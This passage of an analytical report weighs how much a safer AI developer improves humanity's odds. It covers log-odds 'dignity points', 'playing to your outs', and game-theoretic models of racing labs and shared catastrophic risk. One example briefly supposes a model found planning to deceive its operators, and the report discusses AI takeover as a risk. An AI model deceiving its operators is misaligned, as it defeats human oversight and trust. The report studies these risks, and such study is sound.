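The flat belief can't extend indefinitely, as the Global Priorities Project article notes, and its edges matter most to people with extreme estimates. An optimist who puts the probability of success at 99% can gain at most one percentage point. For a pessimist who puts it at 1%, the gain depends on the reason for the pessimism. If alignment is certainly possible but Hasty's effort is barely above the lowest plausible difficulty, doubling the effort still adds 10 points. If the pessimist instead gives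 a 97% chance to alignment being impossible, and Hasty's effort is otherwise a third of the way up the range of plausible difficulties, doubling it adds only 0.3 points.

Cotton-Barratt accounts for the possibility that a problem is impossible by multiplying the value of work by the chance that a solution exists. In a follow-up essay, he finds that the problem's highest plausible difficulty, y, matters much less. If people have already put in an effort of z, the chance that a little more work succeeds is proportional to 1 / log(y / z). Raising y from 100 times z to 10,000 times z therefore only halves that chance, if the chance of eventual success stays the same. He adds that extra work may also be nearly useless if a solution is still far out of reach, as with sending people to other stars. For alignment, it therefore matters more whether the problem is solvable, and whether present efforts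 are anywhere near enough, than exactly how hard the problem could be in the worst case.

Some specific knowledge about alignment's difficulty would bring the hump back. Cotton-Barratt considers a problem that people could certainly solve by a slow, repetitive method, though a quicker one might exist. The probability distribution over the problem's difficulty then has a spike at the effort the slow method requires. If alignment had such a method, and Careful would put in that effort while Hasty would not, the choice of leader could decide the outcome in most of the cases where nobody found a quicker method.

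Unlike most research problems, alignment also has a deadline. Cotton-Barratt usually counts the benefit of extra work as getting a solution sooner, since others would find it eventually. But an alignment solution may be worth nothing if it comes after an uncontrollable system exists, so the relevant effort is the work the leader does before then.

A single best guess of the difficulty can hide this uncertainty. finm (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, warns that people who treat the difficulty as known may greatly overstate how much their own effort matters. Suppose Careful's supporters estimate that alignment needs 110 units. Hasty's 100 would fall just short and Careful's 120 would be enough, so success seems to depend entirely on who leads. If they instead allow for any difficulty from 10 to 10,000 units, Careful's lead adds 2.6 percentage points to the probability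 of success. A single best guess can also make care look useless. Someone who guesses 1,000 units would conclude that Hasty and Careful would both fail, but with the same range of uncertainty they should also expect Careful to add 2.6 points.

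## What do log-odds "dignity points" measure, and should they guide choices?

Near the bottom of the logistic curve, even doubling the odds barely changes the probability of success, so people who think humanity is there will find little encouragement in measuring gains in probability. In "Death With Dignity", a blog post published on 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky proposed that they count gains in log-odds instead. He was writing about humanity's survival, which is slightly broader than alignment success because people would also survive if nobody built very capable AI, but the arithmetic is the same.

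### The April Fools' Day post

Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, and he presented the post as MIRI's announcement of a new strategy. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. He thought our chances of survival were so low that "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%", and that people struggle to keep working for such a gain. He therefore offered them the reachable goal of helping humanity die with slightly more dignity. The unit of dignity is the bit, so a project that doubles a tiny chance of survival earns one point.

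Yudkowsky can't have meant exactly 0%, since doubling a zero chance leaves it at zero, and a probability of zero has no defined log-odds. Readers disagreed about what he meant. One colleague took it to mean a chance too low to estimate well, but said he wouldn't believe a figure as low as one in a billion.

A project can earn points even if everyone still dies. Suppose researchers find signs that a model is planning to deceive its operators, and the company's managers hear the warning but carry on for reasonable-sounding reasons. Yudkowsky considers that a more dignified end than one in which nobody looked. He would also give the more careful companies credit for stopping, even if a less careful one destroyed the world about a year later.

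Near the end of the post, an imagined reader asks whether it is all an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky says of course it is, or rather a preview of what he might need to say later, and explains that he wanted to leave an easy retreat for readers who couldn't bear the message. He was mostly serious, and Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, recalled hearing him say nearly all of it on days other than April 1. Yudkowsky had already said in September 2021, in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, that he saw no way out through hard work alone, but that people could still prepare for an unknown miracle by trying to die with more dignity in the future he actually expected.

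*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains that people who care about survival but see no decent chance of it may do nothing, instead of doing whatever would help most. They can try to change how their minds work, which is very hard, talk themselves into hope, or change their goal. Yudkowsky recommends changing the goal to raising the log-odds of survival. Someone who talks themselves into believing that a plan will work tends to make worse predictions about AI in general. Aiming for log-odds also carries some risk of bad decisions, but it doesn't distort their beliefs about the world.

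Yudkowsky didn't think every point deserved the same effort, though. He wrote that he had fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when survival seemed about 50% likely, because effort changes the probability more where the curve is steeper. By 2022 he was trying a little less hard. Doubling the odds earns one point from any starting chance, so someone who cared only about points would not have eased off for that reason. He was still deciding how hard to try based on how much his effort could raise the probability of survival.

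### What the points do to a safer developer

If having Careful in the lead instead of Hasty doubles the odds of survival, it earns one dignity point whether the chance under Hasty is 0.1% or 50%. But it adds about 167 times as much to the probability of survival when that chance is 50%. Measured in points, the hump in the value of a safer developer disappears, and a pessimist has as much reason as anyone to care who leads. But switching to points changes neither the developers nor the number of people they would save.

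The two measures can also rank improvements in opposite orders. The last column of this table again assumes eight billion lives are at stake.

| Change in the chance of survival | Gain in bits | Gain in percentage points | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 3.3 | 0.09 | 7 million |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 8 million |
| 50% to 60% | 0.6 | 10 | 800 million |
| 50% to 66.7% | 1.0 | 16.7 | 1.3 billion |

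Raising the probability of alignment success from 0.01% to 0.1% adds over five times as many bits of log-odds as raising it from 50% to 60%, but the second change adds 111 times as much probability.

### Why people shouldn't maximise expected log-odds

If people know the chance of survival under each option, the option with the highest probability also has the highest log-odds, so both measures lead to the same choice. Probability and log-odds can rank the options differently when people are unsure of those chances and average over the possibilities.

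Imagine a donor who thinks alignment is equally likely to be very hard, giving humanity a 0.01% chance of survival, or moderately hard, giving it a 50% chance. She can fund work that helps only in the very hard case, raising 0.01% to 0.1%, or work that helps only in the moderate case, raising 50% to 60%. The first option raises the log-odds by 1.7 bits on average and the second by 0.3, so she will fund the first if she maximises expected log-odds. That raises humanity's overall chance of survival from 25.005% to 25.05%, while the second option would raise it to 30% and save nearly 400 million more lives in expectation.

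She can avoid this mistake by averaging the probabilities before converting to log-odds. The work for the moderate world then adds 0.36 bits, and the work for the very hard world adds about 0.003.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post raised the same problem using a gamble, which we can apply to the two developers. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.5% if Hasty leads. If Careful leads, it is either 0.1% or 1%, with equal probability, depending on whether Careful's untried methods work. Careful is the better choice because its average chance is higher, at 0.55%. But its average log-odds are lower, at −8.3 bits compared with Hasty's −7.6, so someone maximising expected log-odds would choose Hasty.

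The commenter pointed out that such a person might even avoid learning the truth. Before anyone tests Careful's methods, a 0.55% chance corresponds to −7.5 bits. After the test, the log-odds will be either −10.0 or −6.6 bits, which average −8.3. Running the test therefore appears to lose 0.8 bits on average, even though learning how good the methods are harms nobody.

Above 50%, the error reverses and makes people too willing to gamble. Someone maximising expected log-odds would turn down a guaranteed 97% chance of survival for an even gamble between 90% and 99.9%. The gamble averages about 95%, which means about 160 million more deaths in expectation.

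### Where log-odds help

Log-odds are still a good way to describe what an action does, particularly when people start from different estimates. One commenter, who disagreed with most of the post's factual claims, liked its use of log-odds. He imagined a research breakthrough impressive enough to cut his own estimate of doom from 20% to 10%, and thought it might move Yudkowsky's only from 99% to 98%. He would say the breakthrough had halved the risk, while Yudkowsky would say it had removed a hundredth of it, so they would seem to disagree about how good it was. In log-odds, the gains are 1.2 bits and 1.0 bits, so they almost agree about the breakthrough. They disagree about how much else has to go right.

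Another commenter compared this to picking a combination lock in the dark. Learning the first digit is about 3.3 bits of progress, whether the lock has three dials or ten. In the same way, an optimist and a pessimist might agree that Careful's extra testing is worth a tenth of a bit even if they disagree about the overall chance of success. This works only if they agree that the testing is part of the solution. A pessimist who expects today's methods to fail completely on far more capable systems will not count the testing as progress.

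Log-odds also make independent improvements easy to combine. Three improvements that each double the odds add three bits in total, in any order. If the chance of survival starts at 10%, the first adds 8.2 percentage points, the second 12.6 and the third 16.3, so the percentage-point gain from each improvement depends on when it arrives. Ten doublings would raise the chance of survival from 0.1% to just over 50%, with the first adding 0.1 percentage points and the last nearly 17. Yudkowsky accepted that enough dignity points would in principle mean survival, but he expected only a handful of projects to add a few bits each, and further bad news to make the situation look even worse.

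Log-odds can also help show whether supporting Careful does more good than harm. If the support gains 0.01 bits by making Careful likelier to lead but loses 0.02 bits by speeding up the whole field, it does harm overall, whether the probability of success is 1%, 50% or 99%. Both changes are small, so converting them to probabilities multiplies them by the same factor, the slope of the curve at p. If the effects are fixed in bits, a person's p therefore affects how much the support matters but not whether it helps. The supporter may also give up money or a career, and those losses don't shrink when p is near 0 or 1, so a pessimist may still reasonably decide that small gains aren't worth the sacrifice.

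### Is this just the chance of survival under another name?

Some readers asked whether dignity points give different advice from "maxipok", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of an OK outcome. One reply was that they are the same rule with some warnings: success is very unlikely by default, and most plans that seem to offer a small but attractive chance come from people's need to have a plan. Many modest steps would probably still make an unexpected good plan more likely to work. A MIRI colleague also described dignity as a reframing of the aim to survive and flourish, meant to guard against wishful thinking. On this reading, nobody should average log-odds over gambles, because the points were never meant to replace survival as the goal.

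Yudkowsky answered the objection about gambles by distinguishing the short run from the long run. He considered a bet with a 51% chance of doubling a gambler's money and a 49% chance of losing it all. Someone who stakes everything ten times in a row raises their expected wealth by 22% but has a 99.9% chance of ending up with nothing. A gambler who expects to keep playing should therefore stake only part of their money each time. Similarly, he argued, people at the bottom of the curve should pursue gains in log-odds if they expect more chances to do so and no chance to gain a large amount of probability at once. He agreed that in the long run they should try to maximize the probability of success.

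The commenter replied that anyone who really expects to gain log-odds should already have a higher estimate. An honest estimate of the probability already includes the value of later opportunities. In the example of ten doublings, someone confident that the other nine will happen should put survival at about 34% before counting their own contribution, and their own doubling then adds nearly 17 percentage points. If they expect no others, the chance is 0.1% and their doubling adds 0.1 points.

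This leaves a psychological case for dignity points, which is that people are bad at such estimates. A commenter on Ladish's essay argued that when every plan seems to have a 0% chance of success, people may still be able to tell that one is more dignified than another. That may be true, but the evidence is anecdotal. Some readers of Yudkowsky's post said it had persuaded them to start working on alignment, while others found it depressing. Ladish reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation because Yudkowsky kept telling people their plans would fail.

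### Planning for hopeful worlds

The wishful thinking that worried Yudkowsky often takes the form of an argument. Someone has a clever scheme that will almost certainly fail, but reasons that everyone will die anyway if it can't work, so they may as well act as if it will work. This is partly right, because a choice that makes no difference in hopeless worlds should depend only on the other worlds. That is why Chloe could judge a safer leader entirely by the middling worlds.

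His main objection is that survival, if it happens, probably won't come from the particular miracle a person has picked. He thinks it would come from the problem turning out easier than expected in some unforeseen way, and that the people able to take advantage of this would be those who had kept an accurate picture of their situation. As an example of how to prepare, in the 2021 discussion he wanted the ability to run large, unpublished machine-learning projects staffed by trustworthy people, which he thought people would plausibly need in any world where a miracle occurred.

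Yudkowsky adds that people rarely stop at one hopeful assumption. Each time they meet an unwelcome possibility, they decide that they would be doomed if it were true and so might as well assume it is false. Someone who makes three independent assumptions like this, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a 0.8% chance of being real. He thinks that if this reasoning were ever sound, a person could use it only once.

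He also distrusts the estimates behind these schemes. He guesses that a plan he thought certain to work would have about a 50% chance in practice, and that one he gave a 40% chance would have none. He argues that very capable AI is unprecedented, that developers have a small target to hit and can't fully test the system beforehand, and that optimistic plans tend to fail in a similar way in rocketry and computer security. These are reasons to expect unpleasant surprises, but they don't establish his particular figures. Whatever the right figures are, he argues that desperate schemes tend to do active harm, because their inventors dismiss every objection by saying that we're doomed otherwise, and that they take resources from more realistic work.

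A sounder approach is to weight each possible world by its probability and by how much an action changes the outcome there. Suppose plan A adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, but only in a hopeful world that has a 10% chance of being real, while plan B adds two points in every world. People who assume they are in the hopeful world will choose A, but B is better because it adds two points on average and A adds only one.

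Supporters of a safer developer make the same mistake if they think only about worlds in which Careful could succeed. In the other worlds, people might still agree not to build very capable AI, and backing Careful could make that agreement less likely.

### Playing to your outs

Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that people should maximise the log-odds of survival, but he thought "dying with dignity" was a poor way to inspire them. To him the phrase suggested a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He preferred "playing to your outs", an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly works out which cards could still win the game, however unlikely they are to come up, and plays to be ready for them. The player knows that defeat is likely but keeps trying to win. Ladish considered this the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a different mindset.

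He said that playing to your outs doesn't mean betting on one unlikely scheme, and that people with no real outs should look for some, for example by searching for new alignment strategies, finding exceptional researchers or working on policies that would buy time. He thought it was legitimate to work on something that any successful plan would need, even if the rest of the plan will probably never be in place. He ruled out crazy or violent plans, which he considered very unlikely to work. He was confident that talk of dying with dignity was bad for his own motivation, but much less sure that "playing to your outs" would suit other people better.

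Commenters objected that nobody working on AI can list every out, as a Magic player often can. People may therefore play to the outs they have thought of and ruin others they haven't noticed. If they assume no other solution exists, a very destructive plan for buying time can look rational. One commenter argued that even a few such people would be a problem, because it is much easier to invent a plan that does great damage than one that solves alignment. Another expected a hundred people playing to their own outs to work at cross-purposes. Ladish accepted that the danger was real but thought too few people were trying to come up with good plans at all.

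### If humanity isn't at the bottom of the curve

Dignity points matter most if survival is as unlikely as Yudkowsky thinks. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, disagreed with him in *Success without dignity* (2023). He gave humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field working on the danger stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He argued that many successful human projects look terrible from close up, and that society could handle AI badly and still get lucky. He thought humanity was in the range of odds where extra effort is most valuable. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (July 2025), he put the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 even if people remained reckless.

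Karnofsky described his change of mind as "less dignity, more hope". Politicians had become less interested in regulating AI than he had hoped in 2023. But because of how the technology developed, researchers had more time than many had expected to study models that were capable enough to show early versions of the problems and too weak to take over. Karnofsky was using "dignity" in its ordinary sense of behaving well. In Yudkowsky's technical sense, more hope would mean higher log-odds, though people don't earn points when the odds rise because of a lucky fact about the technology.

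The two men also differ about whether partial improvements help. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he had tried and failed to understand the pessimists' view, but he guessed that it assumes a very capable AI will always pursue some goal ruthlessly. If so, a safety measure achieves nothing unless it gets that goal exactly right. He sees no good reason to expect such an AI. Humans have plenty of bad drives and still do useful work, and he thinks imperfectly aligned AIs of roughly human ability could do the same, including helping people align their successors.

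Someone who accepts Karnofsky's estimates has little need for dignity points, because doubling the odds would then raise the probability of success enough to be worth pursuing for that gain alone.

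## How much of the difference between two developers reaches the world once rivals and racing are counted?

A commenter on the online forum LessWrong imagined an Anthropic employee who puts the chance of doom at 15% if Anthropic builds AGI and at 30% if another company does. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. The employee might prefer a worldwide pause but doubt that governments will agree to one, and so conclude that Anthropic should stay at the frontier.

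Another user replied that the calculation must also include the chance that Anthropic builds AGI first, and the chance that the other companies then don't build it too, as they would by default. The first commenter agreed that Anthropic's net effect is not the 15-point difference. The two figures were about who builds AGI first, and that company might have a large influence on the technology's first uses and on later regulation, even without keeping a monopoly.

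If doom means alignment failure, the employee believes success is 70% likely if a rival leads and 85% likely if Anthropic does. By those estimates, Anthropic's lead would multiply the odds of success by about 2.4.

### The net value of support

With faster racing as the side effect, the earlier sum for the value of support becomes

net gain = Δq × G − a

Here Δq is the rise in the chance that the safer developer shapes the outcome, G is the gap between the two developers, and a is the amount by which faster racing lowers the chance of success, whoever leads. If support makes the safer developer 10 percentage points likelier to shape the outcome, the employee's 15-point gap produces a gain of 1.5 points, before subtracting any loss from faster racing. The next table applies the same advantage in the odds to other starting points. Its last column shows how far a faster race would have to cut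 the odds of success to cancel the gain, if the safer developer had no chance of leading without the support.

| Success probability if a rival leads | If the safer developer leads | Gain from a 10-point change in who leads (percentage points) | Cut in the odds that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4% | 0.14 | 12% |
| 70% | 85% | 1.5 | 7% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.06 | 6% |

If acceleration lowered the probability of success by 0.2 percentage points, most of the gain would remain at 70%, but the loss would exceed the gain at 1% and 99%. A faster race probably doesn't lower every starting probability by the same number of points, though. If it cuts the odds by a fixed proportion instead, the break-even point is fairly similar in all three rows, and the pessimist can tolerate the most acceleration. In that case, a person's p mainly determines how much is at stake, and whether the support helps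 at all depends more on how much it speeds up the race.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain why racing makes developers less safe. Developers can safely handle AI up to some level of capability, which safety research gradually raises. They stay safe only while their most capable system remains below that level. The paper argues that racing developers spend less time at each level of capability, so they have made less safety progress by the time they reach any given level.

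Gan's model allows a rough estimate of the effect of moving the whole industry forward by a month. In his baseline, three labs race through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 25% chance of success. At that speed, moving forward by a month adds about 0.083 to the cumulative hazard, which lowers the chance of success by 2.0 percentage points. If a developer has 2.4 times the odds of success, making it 10 points more likely to lead raises the overall chance by 2.0 points. The two effects therefore roughly cancel if supporting that developer also brings the industry forward by a month. In his milder case, where success is 75% likely, both effects are about 1.3 points, so the break-even point is again about a month.

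These scenarios are only illustrative, but they give a sense of scale. One engineer's decision to join Anthropic has a tiny effect on who leads and how fast the industry moves. Founding the company had a larger effect. If it gave Anthropic a one-in-four chance of leading, it could have sped up the industry by a little over two months before the harm outweighed the good.

### Must one system be safe, or all of them?

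So far, this report has treated the leader's care as the only care that matters. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* states the underlying assumption that the first superintelligent system can defeat any later one or prevent its creation. On that assumption, a careless rival's later system can do no harm if the first system is aligned.

If no system gains that kind of control, every developer's system may have to be safe. Suppose there are three developers, each with a 70% chance of building a safe system. If their chances are independent, all three succeed with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. Replacing one of them with a developer at 85% raises this to 42%. The improvement is the 15-point gap multiplied by the chance that both of the others succeed.

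The next table shows the effect of replacing one of three equal developers with the safer one. In cases where the first system determines the outcome, each developer is equally likely to build that system.

| Each ordinary developer's chance | Safer developer's chance | Gain if the first system decides (percentage points) | Gain if all three must be safe (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4% | 0.46 | 0.00014 |
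| 70% | 85% | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.20 | 0.57 |

If all three developers must build safe systems, someone who gives each a 1% chance of doing so should think one careful developer nearly worthless, since the other two will almost certainly fail. The gain is over 3,000 times smaller than if the first system decides the outcome. For people who put each developer's chance above about 58%, the careful developer is worth more when every system must be safe than when the first one decides, because it helps wherever it finishes in the race and the others have a good chance of building safe systems too.

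The calculation changes if the careful company joins the race without replacing anyone. If two developers each have an independent 70% chance of success, both succeed 49% of the time. Adding a third at 85% lowers the chance that all succeed to 42%, because one more system could go wrong. If only the first system matters and each developer is equally likely to build it, the newcomer raises the chance of success from 70% to 75%. By starting a more careful company, Anthropic's founders could therefore have made the world safer or more dangerous, depending on whether every developer must succeed or only the first.

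Independence is a strong assumption, because the developers face the same problem. In the threshold model, where each developer needs to put in a certain amount of effort, all three succeed whenever the least careful one does enough. The chance that all succeed is then 70%, rather than the 34% that independence would give, and replacing one of three equal developers with a better one leaves it at 70%.

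The careful developer's value also depends on why someone is pessimistic. A pessimist might give a 98% chance to alignment being hopeless for everybody and a 2% chance to a middling world in which each developer independently has a 50% chance of success. Each developer's overall chance is still 1%. But if all three must be safe, swapping in the careful developer adds 0.10 percentage points, about 750 times the figure in the table. It would add 0.14 points if the first system determined the outcome. The careful developer is nearly worthless only if the pessimist expects its rivals to fail even in the worlds where it succeeds.

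The truth may lie between the two cases. An aligned first system might help people defend themselves against later systems without being able to stop them all. The less protection it gives, the more a developer's value depends on how the developer affects its rivals.

### How racing changes the choice of safety

The calculations above treat each developer's safety as fixed. In models of AI races, developers choose how safe to be, and the solution is usually a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no developer can gain by changing only its own choice.

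Armstrong and colleagues give each team a capability somewhere between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. A team's score is its capability minus its chosen safety level, and the top scorer builds the first AI. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

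If there are n teams and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each team chooses a safety level of μ / (en), up to a maximum of 1. When μ and e both equal 1, each team chooses 50% if there are two teams, which makes the risk of disaster 50%, and 20% if there are five, which makes the risk 80%.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable one always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e. The average risk rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because a leading team that knows a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions. Lower enmity reduces the risk whether everybody or nobody knows the capabilities. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls to 42% if everybody knows them and to zero if nobody does.

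All these teams have the same attitude to risk, so the model doesn't show what a more conscientious team would add, but it does show how much safety can depend on the size of the lead. Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, which makes success 30% likely. Support that widens the lead to 0.4 raises the chance of success to 40%, while the same support given to the runner-up narrows the lead to 0.2 and lowers the chance to 20%. A donor who backs a careful company in second place may therefore do harm, unless the support carries that company well past the leader.

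Jensen and colleagues allow one developer to be more careful than its rival, meaning that it believes safety is expensive to achieve. They ask whether to subsidise the careful developer's computing power or its rival's. Subsidising the careful developer is better if it is much more careful and only the winner can cause a disaster. If it is only somewhat more careful, subsidising it often lowers safety.

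They explain that helping a careful developer can backfire in a variant where the more careful developer is the one that fears a disaster more. Subsidizing it pushes its reckless rival to sacrifice safety to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for that. Subsidizing the reckless developer instead reduces its pressure to sacrifice safety, and the careful developer gives up less safety to compete than the reckless one would. Helping a much more careful developer also isn't guaranteed to be better if every developer can cause a disaster. A large enough subsidy to any single developer makes success nearly certain, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can be both fast and safe.

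Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many combinations of assumptions but did not prove them. They also assume that developers want to win and value safety only because a disaster would leave them worse off. They acknowledge that someone who cared only about safety would behave differently. How well the warning applies to Anthropic therefore depends partly on what its leaders would give up to avoid a disaster.

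An experiment with human players supports the idea that trailing developers cut corners. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Players in a simple game have far less at stake than companies, but a supporter of Careful should at least expect Hasty to react if Careful pulls ahead.

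### Does one developer's caution spread?

A careful company can make its rivals slow down or speed up. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same pool of resources, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises. But if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too, according to a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. Founding a careful company could therefore raise the risk by adding a competitor, and lower it if the others believe its commitment to caution.

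Gan finds that one lab's restraint only partly spreads to its rivals. If one of the three racing labs he models cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A rule imposing the same restraint on all three would cut the risk to 6%.

Any lab can cause the catastrophe in Gan's model, so avoiding it requires every system to be safe. The restrained lab removes nearly all of its own third of the hazard, which alone would lower the risk to about 61%. Its influence on rivals lowers the risk by only another four percentage points. A smaller act of restraint may not affect rivals at all, and if the commercial prize were smaller relative to the rest of the labs' value, they would respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

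The economist Mattias Polborn, one of Bueno de Mesquita's co-authors, reaches a different result about the number of players in an earlier model (Polborn 2025). In that model, players choose how much dangerous activity to undertake. The danger arises only when there are at least two players, but having more makes them less reckless. Polborn also finds that the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last. In such a race, making an already careful developer more careful changes nothing, so restraining the most reckless one would do more good.

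### When a developer believes it is the safer one

The people running a company may be more confident of its safety advantage than outsiders are, and this can make them race harder. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players deciding whether to deploy AGI first. Deployment costs I, success brings the winner a prize of V, and failure costs both players D. If the chance of success is π and the loser of the race gets nothing, the payoffs are

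deploying first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

coming second = −(1 − π)D

The expected harm from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the payoffs are 10 for the prize, −1 for deploying and −100 for a catastrophe, and success is 50% likely. Deploying first has an expected value of −46 and coming second −50, so both players race to deploy even though they expect to end up worse off than if nobody did. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the expected values would be −496 and −500, and the advantage of going first would still be 4.

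Now suppose one player, like the imagined Anthropic employee, thinks its own chance of success is 85% and its rival's is 70%. The expected loss from a catastrophe no longer cancels out, because going first seems to reduce it by D × (0.85 − 0.70), which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If D is 100, the premium is 15, and the total advantage of going first is 22.5 instead of 7.5. The premium grows with D, so a player who thinks a catastrophe would be worse is more eager to deploy first.

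If the player is right about both probabilities, going first lowers the risk. But each player may believe it is the safer one, and they can't both be right. Hurrying can also erase the advantage. In Tan's model the chance of success is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how quickly that research makes progress. A developer that would reach 85% by taking its time falls to its rival's 70% if it cuts that time by just over a third. If it cuts the time any further, the rival would have been the safer leader.

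The cancellation assumes that if one player holds back, the other will deploy at the same moment with the same risk. That may be true in the last days of a race, but earlier, holding back can buy time or persuade a rival to do the same. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* compares building with a world in which neither side builds. If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, each side prefers to pause while the other pauses, as long as it thinks its own chance of causing doom is above 10%. The employee's 15% and 30% both exceed that threshold. A careful developer that reduced its own chance of causing doom to 8% would be tempted to build even if everyone else had paused.

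Companies may also restrain one another over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep adjusting their speed as safety research advances. The danger grows as the more capable firm gets further ahead of that research. Each firm may hold back because it expects its rival to hold back too. Hidden progress makes this harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose their level of safety once and can't respond to one another. Openness about capabilities therefore helps most where developers still have time to react to one another.

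### Which results depend on how hard safety is?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets μ in Armstrong and colleagues' model as how hard it is to develop the AI compared with making it fully safe. A low μ means that safety is relatively hard, so precautions greatly reduce a team's chance of winning the race. When μ is close to zero, no team takes any precautions. When nobody knows the teams' capabilities and μ is at least e times the number of teams, every team chooses full safety.

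Adding rivals can raise or lower the risk, depending on μ. Suppose each team knows only its own capability and enmity is 0.5. With μ at 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. With μ at 5, the same change lowers the risk from 3% to just over 1%, because only the less capable teams cut corners and they are less likely to win when there are more teams.

The probability of disaster matters too. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models developers who copy strategies that do well. If skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast and the race is short, unsafe development spreads when its chance of ending in disaster is below about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, it spreads even though the developers would be better off as a group if everyone were safe. Above 78%, safe development spreads without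 regulation, partly because a disaster in this model ruins only those who took the risk.

Fudenberg and Koh's firms share the disaster but behave similarly. They race if the danger is low and hold back if it is high, and at intermediate levels either outcome can last. In Tan's model, the size of the catastrophe doesn't restrain anyone, but its probability has some effect. Racing is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than I / π, where I is the cost of deployment and π is the probability of success. This threshold is twice the cost of deployment if success is 50% likely and 100 times the cost if it is 1% likely.

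Jensen and colleagues argue that which developer to help depends mainly on how much harder safety becomes as a system's performance improves. If it becomes much harder, a moderate subsidy should go to the developer that is better at producing performance, because a larger lead lets it spend more on safety. If better performance makes safety no harder, or even easier, and every developer can cause a disaster, it is better to help the weaker developer.

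Developers in these models act on their own beliefs about the danger. A pessimist can't assume that high risk will make companies hold back if the people running them think the risk is low. A careful developer can therefore also help by finding and publishing evidence that changes its rivals' minds.

### Other costs and benefits of having a careful developer

A company's reputation for caution may falsely reassure officials and customers that the problem is under control. On the employee's figures, even the careful company has a 15% chance of causing doom. However, a company's warnings can alarm people more than its reputation reassures them, especially since the warnings come from people who profit from AI. Hubinger's statement that AI could kill everyone is one such warning.

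Careful companies also attract safety researchers who might otherwise have worked for their rivals. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024 after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and Leike later joined Anthropic. Suppose that this movement of talent raises Careful's chance of success from 70% to 85% but lowers each of two rivals' chances from 70% to 63%. The average of the three rises from 70% to 70.3%, which helps if any of them might build the one system that matters. If all three must be safe, the chance of success falls from 34.3% to 33.7%. But researchers may achieve little at a company that ignores them. Tan notes that several of those who left OpenAI in 2024 complained that deployment schedules were taking priority over safety.

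A third worry is that responsible-looking companies weaken the pressure for regulation. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic and five other AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside audits. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and puts no limit on speed. Lawmakers might treat such promises as a substitute for law or as a first draft of it, and the companies' own text suggests that turning the steps into law over time may make sense. Firms can have a selfish reason to want that, since rules that bind everyone relieve them of the pressure to keep up with rivals, as UChicago Harris notes.

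Safety research that a careful developer shares is valuable even if every system must be safe, because it helps rivals too. But safer methods also make labs less afraid to move fast. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace. Because they speed up, the risk falls only to 66%. About three quarters of the benefit remains, so the case for publishing is still strong.

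Good practices may spread too. Cimpeanu and colleagues find that safe behaviour spreads much more easily when a few developers have far more connections than the rest, and that regulators could influence a whole population through a small minority. A prominent careful company might have similar influence. But their simulations involve at least a hundred developers who copy whoever is doing well, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. Practices that require little sacrifice are also the most likely to spread. Gan argues, for example, that a voluntary promise to slow down wouldn't hold, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

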